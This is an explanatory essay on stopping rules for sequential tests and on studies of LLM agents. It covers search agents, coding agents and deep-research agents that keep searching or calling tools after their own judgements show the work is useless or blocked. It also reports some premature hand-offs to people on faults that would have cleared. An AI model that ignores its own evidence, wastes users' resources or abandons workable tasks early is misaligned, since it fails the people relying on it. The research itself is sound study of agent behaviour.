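A gap Δ ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many draws, while cutting the permitted error δ from 5% to 1% less than doubles the number. The constant 8 in the lower bound can't be raised for small δ, because Herbert Robbins proposed a stopping rule in 1970 whose number of draws gets arbitrarily close to (8σ²/Δ²) × ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks.

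### Why a reliable test runs forever at a tie

As the gap goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity. A separate argument shows that at an exact tie, a test whose error is at most δ for every nonzero gap, however small, has at most a 2δ chance of ever stopping. With δ at 5%, it runs forever in at least 90% of cases. The test's first million draws have almost the same probabilities at a tie as they do when the second option is better by a tiny enough amount. When the second option is better, naming the first is an error, so the test does so with probability at most δ. At a tie, the chance that it names the first option within a million draws is therefore also at most δ. The same limit applies to naming the second option, and to any other number of draws, which gives the total of 2δ.

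Counting both answers as correct when the options are equal doesn't help, because the argument uses only the errors the test would make at tiny gaps.

Many experimenters instead stop at the first significant result. They check after each pair of draws whether the difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, the usual 5% criterion. When the options are tied, a single check gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but with unlimited checks the rule is certain to stop and report a difference that doesn't exist. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The sum of k independent noise terms with a standard deviation of 1 keeps climbing back to about √(2k ln ln k), which eventually exceeds 1.96√k or any other fixed multiple of √k. With a gap of one billionth, the rule almost always stops long before the gap could affect the data, and it picks the worse option about half the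 time.

Robbins's rule avoids this by raising the threshold as data accumulate. With δ at 5%, it requires a difference of 3.7 standard deviations after 100 draws, 4.8 after 10,000 and 5.7 after a million. Noise seldom crosses a threshold that rises this fast, so the test usually continues forever when there is a tie.

The 2δ limit also means that if a test is certain to stop at a tie, 2δ must be at least 1. The lowest error rate such a test can guarantee is therefore 50%, which tossing a coin achieves without any data.

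The theory usually excludes ties by definition. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), for example, requires an algorithm to stop and be reliable only where a single option is best. Even if exact ties are rare in practice, near-ties are enough to make the average run infinitely long. Suppose a company runs many tests whose gaps, Δ, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every test with a nonzero gap can end, but the average of 1/Δ² is infinite, so the average number of draws is too. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) simulated 1,000 random problems and found very long maximum runs for two standard algorithms.

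The company can avoid this problem by limiting its average error over all the tests instead of its error in each one. Only 1% of the tests have a gap below 0.01, so guessing in those cases adds at most half a percentage point to the overall error rate.

### Algorithms that miss an answer that exists

An algorithm choosing among more than two options can run forever even when one option is clearly best. *Fixing the Loose Brake* (Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two popular algorithms, using three options with means of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9.

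The first algorithm, Successive Elimination, samples every remaining option once per round. It permanently drops any option whose average trails the leader's by more than a margin, which shrinks as data accumulate. If the best option's first draw is very low, the algorithm drops it. When this leaves two equal options, the algorithm can't drop either one as long as their averages stay within the expected range of their true value.

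KL-LUCB, the second algorithm, never drops an option, but it can stop sampling one. In each round it samples the current leader and the rival with the highest plausible mean. If the first draw from the best option is bad enough, that option is never in the pair, so the algorithm never samples it again or corrects its estimate. It keeps comparing the two equal options, whose confidence intervals always overlap.

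The proof gives only a lower limit on the probability of this failure, about 10⁻²⁹⁹ when δ is 1%. Balagopalan and colleagues attribute the tiny figure to a loose calculation, and their simulations support this explanation. They ran Successive Elimination 1,000 times on the three options and cut off any run that reached 30,000 draws. In every run they cut off, the algorithm had already eliminated the best option. A finite simulation can't show that those runs would never have ended, but the researchers expect many would have run forever.

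Both algorithms satisfy the usual guarantees anyway. The standard definition of reliability is

P(τ < ∞ and the answer is wrong) ≤ δ

so a run that never ends doesn't count as an error. The usual guarantee about speed says that the algorithm finishes within some number of draws with probability at least 1 − δ, which places no limit on the remaining runs. If even one run in a billion never ends, the average length is infinite. The practice continues in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026), where one proof bounds the stopping time only under a favourable event that keeps the best option in play.

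An experimenter could avoid the trap by sampling all options equally until the end, but this can take far more samples than necessary. Suppose there are 100 options, and one rival is 0.1 below the best while the other 98 are 1.0 below it. With equal sampling, the number of samples needed grows with the number of options divided by the square of the smallest gap, which is 100/0.01 = 10,000. With an algorithm that soon stops sampling poor options, it grows with the sum of 1/gap² over the rivals, which is 100 + 98 = 198.

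### Restarting so that long runs become rare

Balagopalan and colleagues' repair, BrakeBooster, runs many independent copies of an existing algorithm, each with a cap on its draws. If more than half of the copies reach the cap, BrakeBooster discards the results and starts a new stage. Otherwise it returns the most common answer among the copies that finished. Both the number of copies and the cap increase over time, because nobody knows in advance how long a run needs.

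Each copy starts from scratch, so bad luck in one doesn't remove the best option from the others. Each has an error rate of at most about 3.4%, and voting reduces this sharply. With an overall δ of 1%, the first stage uses 22 copies. It can return a wrong answer only if at least six copies finish with a wrong answer, and the probability of that is at most about 1 in 14,000.

The probability that BrakeBooster is still running after T draws is at most

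exp(−T / (T\* × O(log T)))

once T is large enough. T\* is the number of draws within which the original algorithm usually finishes, and O(log T) is a factor that grows no faster than a multiple of log T. Apart from this factor, each further block of T\* draws multiplies the bound by the same fraction. An older algorithm, LUCB1, is also certain to stop, but its known bound of 4δ/T² falls much more slowly.

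In a simulation with four options, one at 1.0 and three at 0.9, BrakeBooster stopped all 1,000 runs of Successive Elimination within a million draws. By about 50,000 draws, it had finished as large a share of its runs as the original algorithm.

BrakeBooster needs extra samples in ordinary runs because it discards its data whenever it starts a new stage. Balagopalan and colleagues call this resetting less practical and ask whether a simpler algorithm could avoid it. Their guarantee also requires a single best option. If the top two are tied, T\* is infinite and BrakeBooster doesn't help.

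### Accepting an option that is close enough

The standard way to handle ties is to accept any option whose mean is within a tolerance ε of the best. For two options, the experimenter can keep a confidence interval for the first mean minus the second, choosing the first option once the whole interval is above −ε and the second once it is all below +ε. One of these must happen by the time the interval's half-width falls to ε. With intervals based on Robbins's rule and δ at 5%, every run ends within about 9,100 draws for a tolerance of 0.1 and 1.3 million for a tolerance of 0.01, and runs end sooner when the gap between the means is large.

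The designer has to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter. For the web page, this means comparing the extra earnings with the cost of more testing, as in any value-of-information calculation. A tolerance of one cent per visitor might suit a small shop but cost a very large one a lot of money. If the designer sets the tolerance to zero because every improvement counts, the experiment is no longer guaranteed to stop.

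With three or more options, the tolerance limits how long a run can last after it drops the best option early, but the run can still be far longer than the usual guarantee suggests. In a revised version of their paper, Balagopalan and colleagues note that a run can take on the order of K/ε² draws, where K is the number of options and ε is the tolerance. Suppose the means are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.01. A normal run only has to detect a gap of 0.5. An unlucky run that drops the best option has to compare the other two to within 0.01, and then returns an option 0.5 worse than the best.

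A fixed number of draws also guarantees an end, but it doesn't control the error when the gap is small. After 1,700 draws split equally between two options, choosing the higher average is wrong about 2% of the time if the gap is 0.1, and 42% of the time if it is 0.01. Without knowing the gap, the experimenter can't tell which error rate applies. *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (2026) studies another approach, which lets the experimenter decline to name a winner. A near-tie can then end without a winner, but the designer still has to decide when to give up.

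### When observations are not independent

These calculations assume that each draw is independent and comes from a distribution that doesn't change. An AI agent reading web pages rarely has such data, because ten articles may all repeat one press release. If every pair of sources has a correlation of ρ in its errors, n sources are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, a hundred sources are worth about nine, and no number of sources is worth more than ten. An agent that treats them as independent becomes confident too soon. One that allows for the correlation may find that its required certainty or tolerance is out of reach, and it then needs a limit on its search or permission to answer that it can't tell.

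The argument about ties carries over better than the sample sizes, because it doesn't assume independence. It needs only two situations that require different answers but produce almost the same observations over any finite run. If an agent must choose between two explanations but can't get evidence that separates them, no stopping rule can guarantee both that the agent will stop and that its error rate will be low.

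Agents could plausibly also fall into the trap in Successive Elimination. A software-repair agent might dismiss the true cause of a fault after one misleading test, then compare two wrong causes that fit the evidence equally well. Restarting could bring the true cause back, but BrakeBooster's guarantee wouldn't apply, because copies of the same model reading the same misleading log can all make the same mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees are possible in Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent whose actions change what it faces next.

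## Search agents that know their results are useless and keep searching

A sequential test such as Wald's has a rule for turning accumulated evidence into a decision. A search agent built on a language model may have no working equivalent. It can recognise that one result after another is useless and still keep searching. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using a search tool they could make fail on demand.

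In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had to answer a question with a search tool that had stopped working. It called every result irrelevant, and at step 6 it recalled a relevant fact from memory. It still kept searching until it ran out of actions, and never answered. When the harness made it answer after five useless results, it got the same question right.

### A search tool that fails on schedule

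The questions come from HotpotQA, a public dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question has its own knowledge base, which contains those two paragraphs and eight distractors. The agent can search, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish with an answer. It can take at most eight actions per question, including the answer, and unanswered questions count as wrong. The basic prompt doesn't include the action limit or the scoring rule.

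The experiment makes the tool fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. The failures follow six schedules, called regimes. The source works throughout, fails throughout, fails for the first one, two or three results and then recovers, or works at first and fails from the third result on. An agent that leaves at the first useless result misses the evidence from any source that would have recovered, while one that never leaves wastes all its actions on a source that never works. Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below are averages over the six regimes.

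The researchers tested seven agents. Four use open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The fifth, Search-R1, is a 7-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning on search tasks. The other two are Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5. The main test has 300 questions, but Sonnet 5 received only 100 of them.

### Measuring judgement, belief and action separately

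After each result, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the agent in the copy whether that result was useful. They treat its one-word reply as its judgement, then discard the copy so the question can't affect the run. In another copy, the agent estimates its chance of success if it continues and if it answers now, and they treat these estimates as its belief. Its action is whatever it does next in the original conversation.

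An agent that answers more often after four or five useless results than after one or two may not be reacting to the results. If a source fails from the start, a longer run of useless results also means that more time has passed. A simulated agent that ignores its results and always answers at its sixth action scores +0.5 on a test for this pattern.

The time-matched contrast Δ avoids this by comparing runs at the same step. In the first group, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In the second, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Δ is the share of the first group that answers minus the share of the second, pooled over decisions after three to six results:

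Δ = Σ w_t (a_t − b_t) / Σ w_t, with w_t = n_t m_t / (n_t + m_t)

Here a_t and b_t are the shares of the two groups that answer after t results, and n_t and m_t are the sizes of the groups. Steps where both groups are large get more weight.

Suppose, to keep the example short, that only decisions after five and six results count:

| Results so far | Answers when all results seemed useless | Answers when an earlier result seemed useful | Difference | Weight |
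|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0.333 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 0.167 | 2 |

Then Δ = (4 × 0.333 + 2 × 0.167) / 6, or about 0.28. These invented agents are more likely to stop when the useless results form an unbroken run. If stopping depended only on the number of steps taken, both groups would answer equally often at each step and Δ would be zero. Δ would be negative if the agents answered mainly after finding something useful.

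Δ measures only what influences an agent's decision to stop. An agent that has found a useful fact has good reason to answer, so a negative Δ isn't a fault in itself. A high Δ also doesn't guarantee many correct answers.

### Accurate judgements and few answers

Every model whose judgements the researchers recorded called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. The models did not call everything useless, however. When a paragraph with a supporting fact first appeared, most called it useful 77–98% of the time, though Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

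The agents rarely acted on these judgements. After judging five results in a row useless from a source that always failed, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284, but when the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 (40%) right. It had been able to answer many of these questions from memory.

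The agents' stated beliefs don't support the idea that they generally continued because they expected the source to recover, which could have justified continuing. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points on bad sources, but it answered at only 32 of them.

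When the three smallest models answered after judging their results useless for the fifth time, they succeeded 15–17% of the time. If they kept searching instead, they succeeded at most 7% of the time and made about two and a half more tool calls. Answering was therefore better than searching again, even ignoring the extra calls. This comparison covers only sources that did not recover after failing five times.

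Without help, all four open models had a negative Δ. This could simply reflect answers based on useful evidence, so Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of earlier useful results from that of the length of the useless run. Each additional time the 7–8B models judged their results useless, their probability of answering fell by 0.01 to 0.02, whereas it would clearly rise in an agent whose doubts accumulated.

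### What changes when the prompt says more

The researchers then added possible remedies to the prompt, one or two at a time. Each cell below gives Δ, then success:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | −0.11; 19.2% | −0.02; 26.3% | −0.06; 44.8% | −0.07; 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16; 21.3% | −0.19; 26.9% | −0.32; 42.3% | +0.01; 51.7% |
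| Stated budget | −0.18; 32.8% | −0.10; 31.2% | −0.20; 46.4% | 0.00; 58.1% |
| Stated stopping rule | −0.31; 20.6% | +0.09; 26.7% | −0.18; 43.9% | +0.08; 52.6% |
| Budget and price per call | −0.18; 32.6% | −0.17; 31.7% | −0.19; 45.8% | +0.09; 57.5% |
| Visible count of useless results | −0.24; 36.0% | −0.14; 26.6% | −0.15; 42.6% | Not run |
| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33; 23.7% | +0.37; 32.8% | +0.33; 47.4% | +0.33; 57.2% |
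| Stated budget and enforced rule | +0.21; 37.5% | +0.27; 33.7% | +0.20; 47.8% | +0.19; 57.8% |

Agents may keep searching because they treat finding a source as required. One way to test this is to tell them they can answer from memory. Doing so barely changed the behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, and its success rate when the source failed permanently rose from 0.7% to 20.0%. But when the source recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions, and its success rate fell from 50.0% to 36.7%.

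Agents given the stated budget were told that they had eight actions, shown how many remained and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. They were also given the permission to answer from memory. Their success rate roughly matched that under the enforced rule for three of the models and was 9.1 percentage points higher for Qwen2.5-7B. When the source was failing, however, the 7–8B models gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action, because the budget was about to run out.

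Doubling the budget to sixteen actions moved these three models' typical answer on a permanently failing source from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Qwen2.5-7B's average number of tool calls there rose from 6.8 to 13.4, while its success rate went from 9.0% to 9.3%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B also made about twice as many calls, and their success rates fell slightly. Qwen3-32B's typical answer moved only from the sixth action to the seventh, but it made 46% more calls on the failing source without any overall gain in success. With the enforced rule, doubling the budget did not change when any model typically answered.

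If search calls carry no penalty and the agent knows its deadline, it loses nothing by waiting until its last action to answer. Stating a budget is therefore a reasonable way to get an answer, but it doesn't stop the useless searching before the deadline.

The stated stopping rule told agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, while the other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on 200 questions, also only partly complied. Its success rate was 51.8% without help, 56.1% with the stated rule and 61.1% with the enforced rule.

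With a penalty of 0.05 per call and a correct answer worth 1, the 7–8B models still waited for the deadline to answer. Qwen3-32B began to respond to its judgements, but its success was no higher than with the budget alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question and reached 66.3% success, higher than with the enforced rule, but it did so without regard to the evidence. On a version of Δ that uses the failure schedule instead of the agent's judgements, it scored +0.01, compared with +0.05 with the stated rule. Its lead in success is also partly an artefact, because the runs with the penalty included a reminder about the answer format. The earlier runs lacked this reminder, and formatting errors and truncated replies had spoiled 4–5% of them.

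To test whether the agents judged each result correctly but lost count, the researchers wrote each judgement and the running total into the conversation, and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed negative in all three models. Qwen2.5-7B had much higher success, but it achieved this by answering early regardless of the count.

### A second tool to switch to

Leaving a source may be harder when the only alternative is to guess. In another experiment, the agents could switch to a backup search with an intact copy of the knowledge base. The prompt described it as slower and more expensive, and recommended it when ordinary search gave no useful results. Here Δ measures leaving the first tool, either by switching or by answering:

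| Model | Switched by the fourth action when the first tool always failed | Δ and success without help | Δ and success when the harness disabled the first tool after five useless results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | −0.54; 38.3% | −0.29; 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | −0.06; 33.4% | +0.26; 38.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | −0.09; 52.9% | +0.30; 54.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | +0.02; 63.9% | +0.03; 64.6% |

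Qwen3-32B handled the problem well even though its Δ is near zero. It usually switched tools after the first useless result, which is sensible when a working alternative is available, so it had few long runs of useless results to respond to. Llama-3.1-8B had the same alternative but mostly ignored it. It succeeded 5% of the time when its first tool failed throughout, compared with 50% when that tool worked.

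### A stopping rule that the harness enforces

Under the enforced rule, the harness prompts the agent for the one-word judgement after each result. After five consecutive "useless" replies, the harness removes every action except answering. A useful result resets the count.

Δ is positive by design because the harness stops the agent on exactly the pattern that Δ detects, so success rate is a better test of the rule. The rule raised success by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points for all four open models, and from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding the stated budget helped Qwen2.5-7B most, because without it this model tends to give up after one useless result, long before the rule can act.

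Some of the gain comes from making the model answer at all. The researchers also tested the rule with a random signal that flagged results as useless as often as the model did, but at arbitrary times. Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.2% without the rule, 22.6% with the random signal and 23.7% with its own judgements. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.3%, 29.8% and 32.8%. The accuracy of the models' judgements therefore accounted for 1.1 points of Qwen's 4.5-point gain and 3.0 points of Llama's 6.5-point gain.

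The judgements don't have to come from a language model. A simple program that marked a result useless when it contained few of the question's words did about as well as one. That is plausible here because the false results came from unrelated questions. Another version searched the agent's written reasoning for phrases that dismiss a result, which avoids the three to five extra model calls per question to judge results. Its success rate was within one percentage point of the enforced rule's for three of the open models, but it failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom writes down a judgement.

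The rule can also end a search just before it would have succeeded. In the main test, every temporary failure ended after at most three results, so a threshold of five caused little loss on sources that recovered. When the source recovered only after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. A designer therefore needs some idea of how long real outages last to choose the threshold.

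The best threshold also depends on the penalty for each call. Zhang and colleagues used recorded runs to work out which simple policy would have done best. At a penalty of 0.05 per call, Qwen3-8B should have answered after judging three results in a row useless or after five results of any kind, whichever came first. The enforced rule allowed too much searching at that penalty.

### Whether the judgement itself is distorted

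A rival explanation holds that agents misjudge results because they chose the search themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, call this inertia bias. They collected 245 cases in which a query had returned clearly irrelevant summaries and the right next step was a new search. They tested each case in two versions, one showing the model issuing the query and the other presenting the same results as outside information. GPT-4.1 chose to search again in 20% of cases when the query was shown as its own and in 59% when it wasn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 66% to 87%.

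This experiment, however, measures the model's next action, not its judgement of the results. A model could recognise that a page is irrelevant and open it anyway, and an appendix to *From Inertia to Objectivity* describes agents doing this. Removing the model's authorship also made it less likely to open pages that were worth opening. GPT-4.1's accuracy on those cases fell from 98% to 86%, so part of the effect is a general shift away from opening pages.

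The one-word judgements are better evidence on this point. The agents made them on a copy of the full conversation, with all their own queries in view, and still judged failing sources correctly almost every time. That counts against distorted judgement as the main cause when results are plainly off topic. Distortion could play a larger part when failures are subtle. In a harder test, the knowledge base kept the relevant pages but with every supporting fact removed, and the models called these pages useless only 76–97% of the time. But even after judging results useless five times, they answered on just 5–21% of questions.

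*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds the same gap in decisions about whether to call a tool at all. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined three moves in which an agent in a grid world walked into a wall, and in all three the model correctly reported that the way was blocked.

### Fresh questions and a partial exception

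Zhang, Wan and their co-authors defined Δ after seeing earlier results on the same questions, so they might have chosen a measure that happened to fit. They therefore wrote down their predictions, in their own document rather than an outside registry, and then tested them on 300 new questions. All nineteen tests passed. In the four open models, Δ ranged from −0.09 to −0.03 without help and from +0.30 to +0.35 under the enforced rule. The rule raised success by 3.0 to 6.1 points.

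Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than if it had failed from the third result. Even so, it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule had intervened. The rule raised the agent's success rate on a permanently failing source from 40% to 51%, but the average gain across the six regimes was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

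More reasoning did not produce the same sensitivity. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions on a failing source, up from 11%. But when a source recovered after two failures, it answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions, and its Δ was +0.01. Search-R1's training had not taught it to stop based on the evidence either. It sometimes answered from memory after one or two searches, and on 45% of failing-source questions it searched to the end.

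### How far the result extends

The experiment used ten-paragraph knowledge bases, artificial failures and mostly small models. Real tools also return partial, outdated or subtly wrong results, which are harder to judge and may not come one after another. The scoring penalized a wrong answer no more than no answer, so guessing from memory could only help an agent's score. Where a wrong answer does harm, an agent that abandons a source should often report that it couldn't find the answer.

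Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested that kind of ending with coding agents. They gave eight newer or larger models solvable repair tasks and then blocked the work, for example by making the source files read-only. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent's tool results contained enough evidence to show that it needed help, after 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. The study used fixed criteria to judge when the evidence was sufficient, so these figures don't show what the agents had concluded from it.

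Prompting worked better here than it had for the search agents. Giving agents a tool to hand the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7%. It also led to ten premature hand-offs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, on faults that would have cleared after two failed calls. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. When the harness detected a pattern of failures and reminded this model to review what work was still possible, its hand-offs rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs, although it could still continue.

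## Deep research agents that search on after progress has ended

The agents in the previous experiments had at most eight actions and a search tool that often failed. A deep research agent usually has a working search tool and can run dozens of rounds, so it can waste far more effort. The waste is also harder to notice, because its queries keep returning plausible documents and it writes a sensible reason for each new search.

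In every round, the agent thinks about what it still needs to know, sends a query and reads the results. Soudani and colleagues write the process as

Query → [Think → Search → Observe]* → Answer

where the asterisk means that the agent repeats the bracketed steps as often as it considers necessary. Designers leave the length to the model because they can't know in advance how many rounds a question needs. One search may be enough to find a film's director, while thirty may not be if the question describes the director only through relatives and former colleagues. Some systems add structure to the cycle. WebWeaver revises an outline between searches, and AgentCPM-Report writes its report as it goes and can extend its plan. The model still decides when the work is finished.

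### How progress levels off

Soudani and colleagues tested seven agents. WebWeaver and ReAct, a plain version of the cycle above, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other five ran on smaller models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Each search returned five documents, and a run could last at most 100 rounds.

The questions came from three datasets. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 short-answer questions and a collection of 100,000 documents. NeuCLIR has 74 topics and about 10 million documents, translated from Chinese, Russian and Persian. LegalSearch is a private set of 100 legal questions from Thomson Reuters, whose research laboratory took part in the study. All three include human-checked lists of relevant documents.

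To find out when an agent could first answer, the researchers created a side branch at each round, leaving the main run undisturbed. They told the agent in the branch that it had run out of space and must give its most likely answer, or reply "no candidate" if it had too little evidence. Intermediate accuracy is the share of correct answers from these branches. Intermediate recall is the share of the known relevant documents that the agent has retrieved so far.

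On BrowseComp-Plus, four agents (WebWeaver, ReAct, GPT-oss-20b and AgentCPM-Report) gained little accuracy after the first several rounds. AgentCPM-Explore also levelled off early, but it tended to stop once it had the correct answer. Only GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR kept improving gradually. Recall rose quickly and then flattened for all the agents on all three datasets.

The researchers also classified each retrieved document by whether it was relevant and whether the agent had retrieved it before. As the runs went on, the agents found fewer new documents, relevant or not, and eventually found no new relevant ones. Tongyi-DR averaged 78 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus. At five results per search, it retrieved about 390 results but only about 56 different documents.

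Soudani and colleagues conclude that the agents don't keep track of what they have already found. Their measurements show that the agents kept searching but don't explain why. An agent may also recognise that a search was useless and search again anyway, as the agents with the failing tool did.

Intermediate accuracy also doesn't reflect the value of checking an answer, which some users would want the agent to do. In one run, Tongyi-DR identified a football coach as its answer, then checked a remaining clue about a video review. That check was wasted because the agent had already seen all five documents the search returned.

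### Four signals and a controller

Soudani and colleagues propose four signals that don't require the correct answer.

Criteria coverage measures how many of the question's requirements the agent has met:

Cov_t = (1/|C|) Σ_{c∈C} W(c, t)

C is the list of requirements, and W(c, t) is 1 if the agent has fully covered requirement c by round t, 0.5 if partly, and 0 otherwise. A language model assigns these scores.

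Document novelty is the share of the round's results that the agent has not retrieved before:

Nov_t = |D_t \ D_{1:t−1}| / |D_t|

D_t is the set of documents from round t, and D_{1:t−1} contains those from all earlier rounds.

Query diversity measures how much the latest query differs from the previous one:

Div_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1})

Here e_t is the query's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine is 1 when two queries have the same embedding and lower when they are less similar.

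Similarity to the question, Sim_t = cos(e_t, e_x), measures how close the latest query is to the user's original question x. A very low value may mean the agent has drifted off the subject.

A controller, also a language model, reads these signals after each round and chooses whether the agent should continue, change direction or stop. If it intervenes, another model call diagnoses why the search is stuck and writes a substantially different query. The controller's instructions make novelty the main signal. They allow stopping only after novelty has stayed near zero for many rounds and several interventions have failed, but they give no numerical thresholds.

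Suppose an agent has to identify a novelist who was born on an island, trained as a doctor, won a national prize in the 1960s and has a street named after her. An invented run might go like this:

| Round | New documents | Novelty | Coverage | Diversity | Similarity | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.125 | – | 0.70 | Continue |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.68 | Continue |
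| 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.71 | Continue |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.71 | Intervene |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.55 | 0.52 | Continue |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.12 | 0.54 | Continue |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Intervene |
| 8 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Continue |
| 9 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.30 | 0.54 | Continue |
| 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.03 | 0.54 | Stop |

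By round 4, the agent is rewording one query about prize-winning writers from islands and has covered one of four requirements. The controller switches to a query about doctors who became novelists, which turns up a candidate who fully meets three requirements and partly meets the fourth, for a coverage of 3.5/4 = 0.875. The agent then looks for the street. A second change of direction finds nothing new, so the controller ends the run and the agent names its candidate. Without numerical thresholds, the same controller could reasonably have stopped two rounds earlier or later.

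### What the controller changed

On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller reduced the average number of searches per question by 14 and raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Tongyi-DR, one of the two agents that had kept improving without help, gained the most. Its searches per question fell from 77.8 to 33.6, and its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 47.9%. It had therefore been making many poor searches even while it improved steadily. Excluding Tongyi-DR, the average accuracy gain is about 2 points.

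The new queries came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than those behind several of the agents, which might explain some of the gain. It can't explain all of it, because WebWeaver and ReAct already ran on that model and still gained 3.5 and 3.4 points, slightly more than the average for the other five agents. The controller's calls added a delay of about 10% of the agent's reasoning and search time.

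The controller reduced searches less consistently on the other datasets. On NeuCLIR, five of the seven agents searched more with the controller, and the average fell by about 4 searches only because Tongyi-DR and AgentCPM-Explore searched far less. AgentCPM-Explore's recall there fell from 52.1% to 42.5%, so its shorter runs missed useful documents.

The researchers also removed signals one or two at a time. Averaging their BrowseComp-Plus results over the seven agents gives the following figures. Every version of the controller also had the similarity signal:

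| Signals the controller could use | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 44.4 | 31.2% |
| Novelty, coverage and diversity | 30.5 | 34.5% |
| Novelty and diversity | 28.0 | 33.6% |
| Novelty | 23.8 | 31.5% |
| Diversity | 41.6 | 34.3% |
| Coverage and diversity | 15.1 | 28.0% |

With diversity alone, the controller saved only about three searches per question but produced almost the full gain in accuracy. This may be because it intervened when queries became repetitive, and the new queries found evidence the agent would otherwise have missed. Novelty alone saved many searches but hardly changed accuracy. Coverage without novelty made the controller stop much too soon.

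One of Tongyi-DR's runs shows why changing direction can matter more than stopping. The question described a performer who produced a play with her second husband in the early 1970s, for which both went to prison. Without the controller, the agent spent 89 rounds on general queries about actresses and prosecuted plays, found no relevant documents and gave no answer. With the controller, a new query focused on Turkey, based on the reasoning that the couple probably lived under political repression. That failed, but the next new query focused on Greece under its military junta and returned five relevant documents. The agent correctly named Tzeni Karezi after 13 rounds. Stopping the original run early would have saved effort but left the question unanswered.

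### The price of a correct answer

Xie and colleagues measure over-searching by its cost. Their measure, tokens per correctness, divides the total cost of a set of questions by the number of correct responses:

TPC = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches it runs. Declining to answer counts as correct if the question has no answer.

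Suppose we score a model's token use by counting each token it writes as one, each token it reads as a quarter, and each search as 500. Without searching, the model writes 200 tokens and reads 400 for each of ten questions, and gets six right. Its total is 10 × (200 + 100) = 3,000, or 500 per correct response. With one search per question, it writes 300 tokens, reads 2,000 and gets seven right. The total is now 10 × (300 + 500 + 500) = 13,000, or about 1,857 per correct response. Xie and colleagues treat a rise in this ratio as a sign of over-searching, but a user who badly needs the seventh answer might think it worth the extra 10,000 tokens.

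The weight of 500 tokens per search also looks too low. Xie and colleagues base it on a price of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million written tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens.

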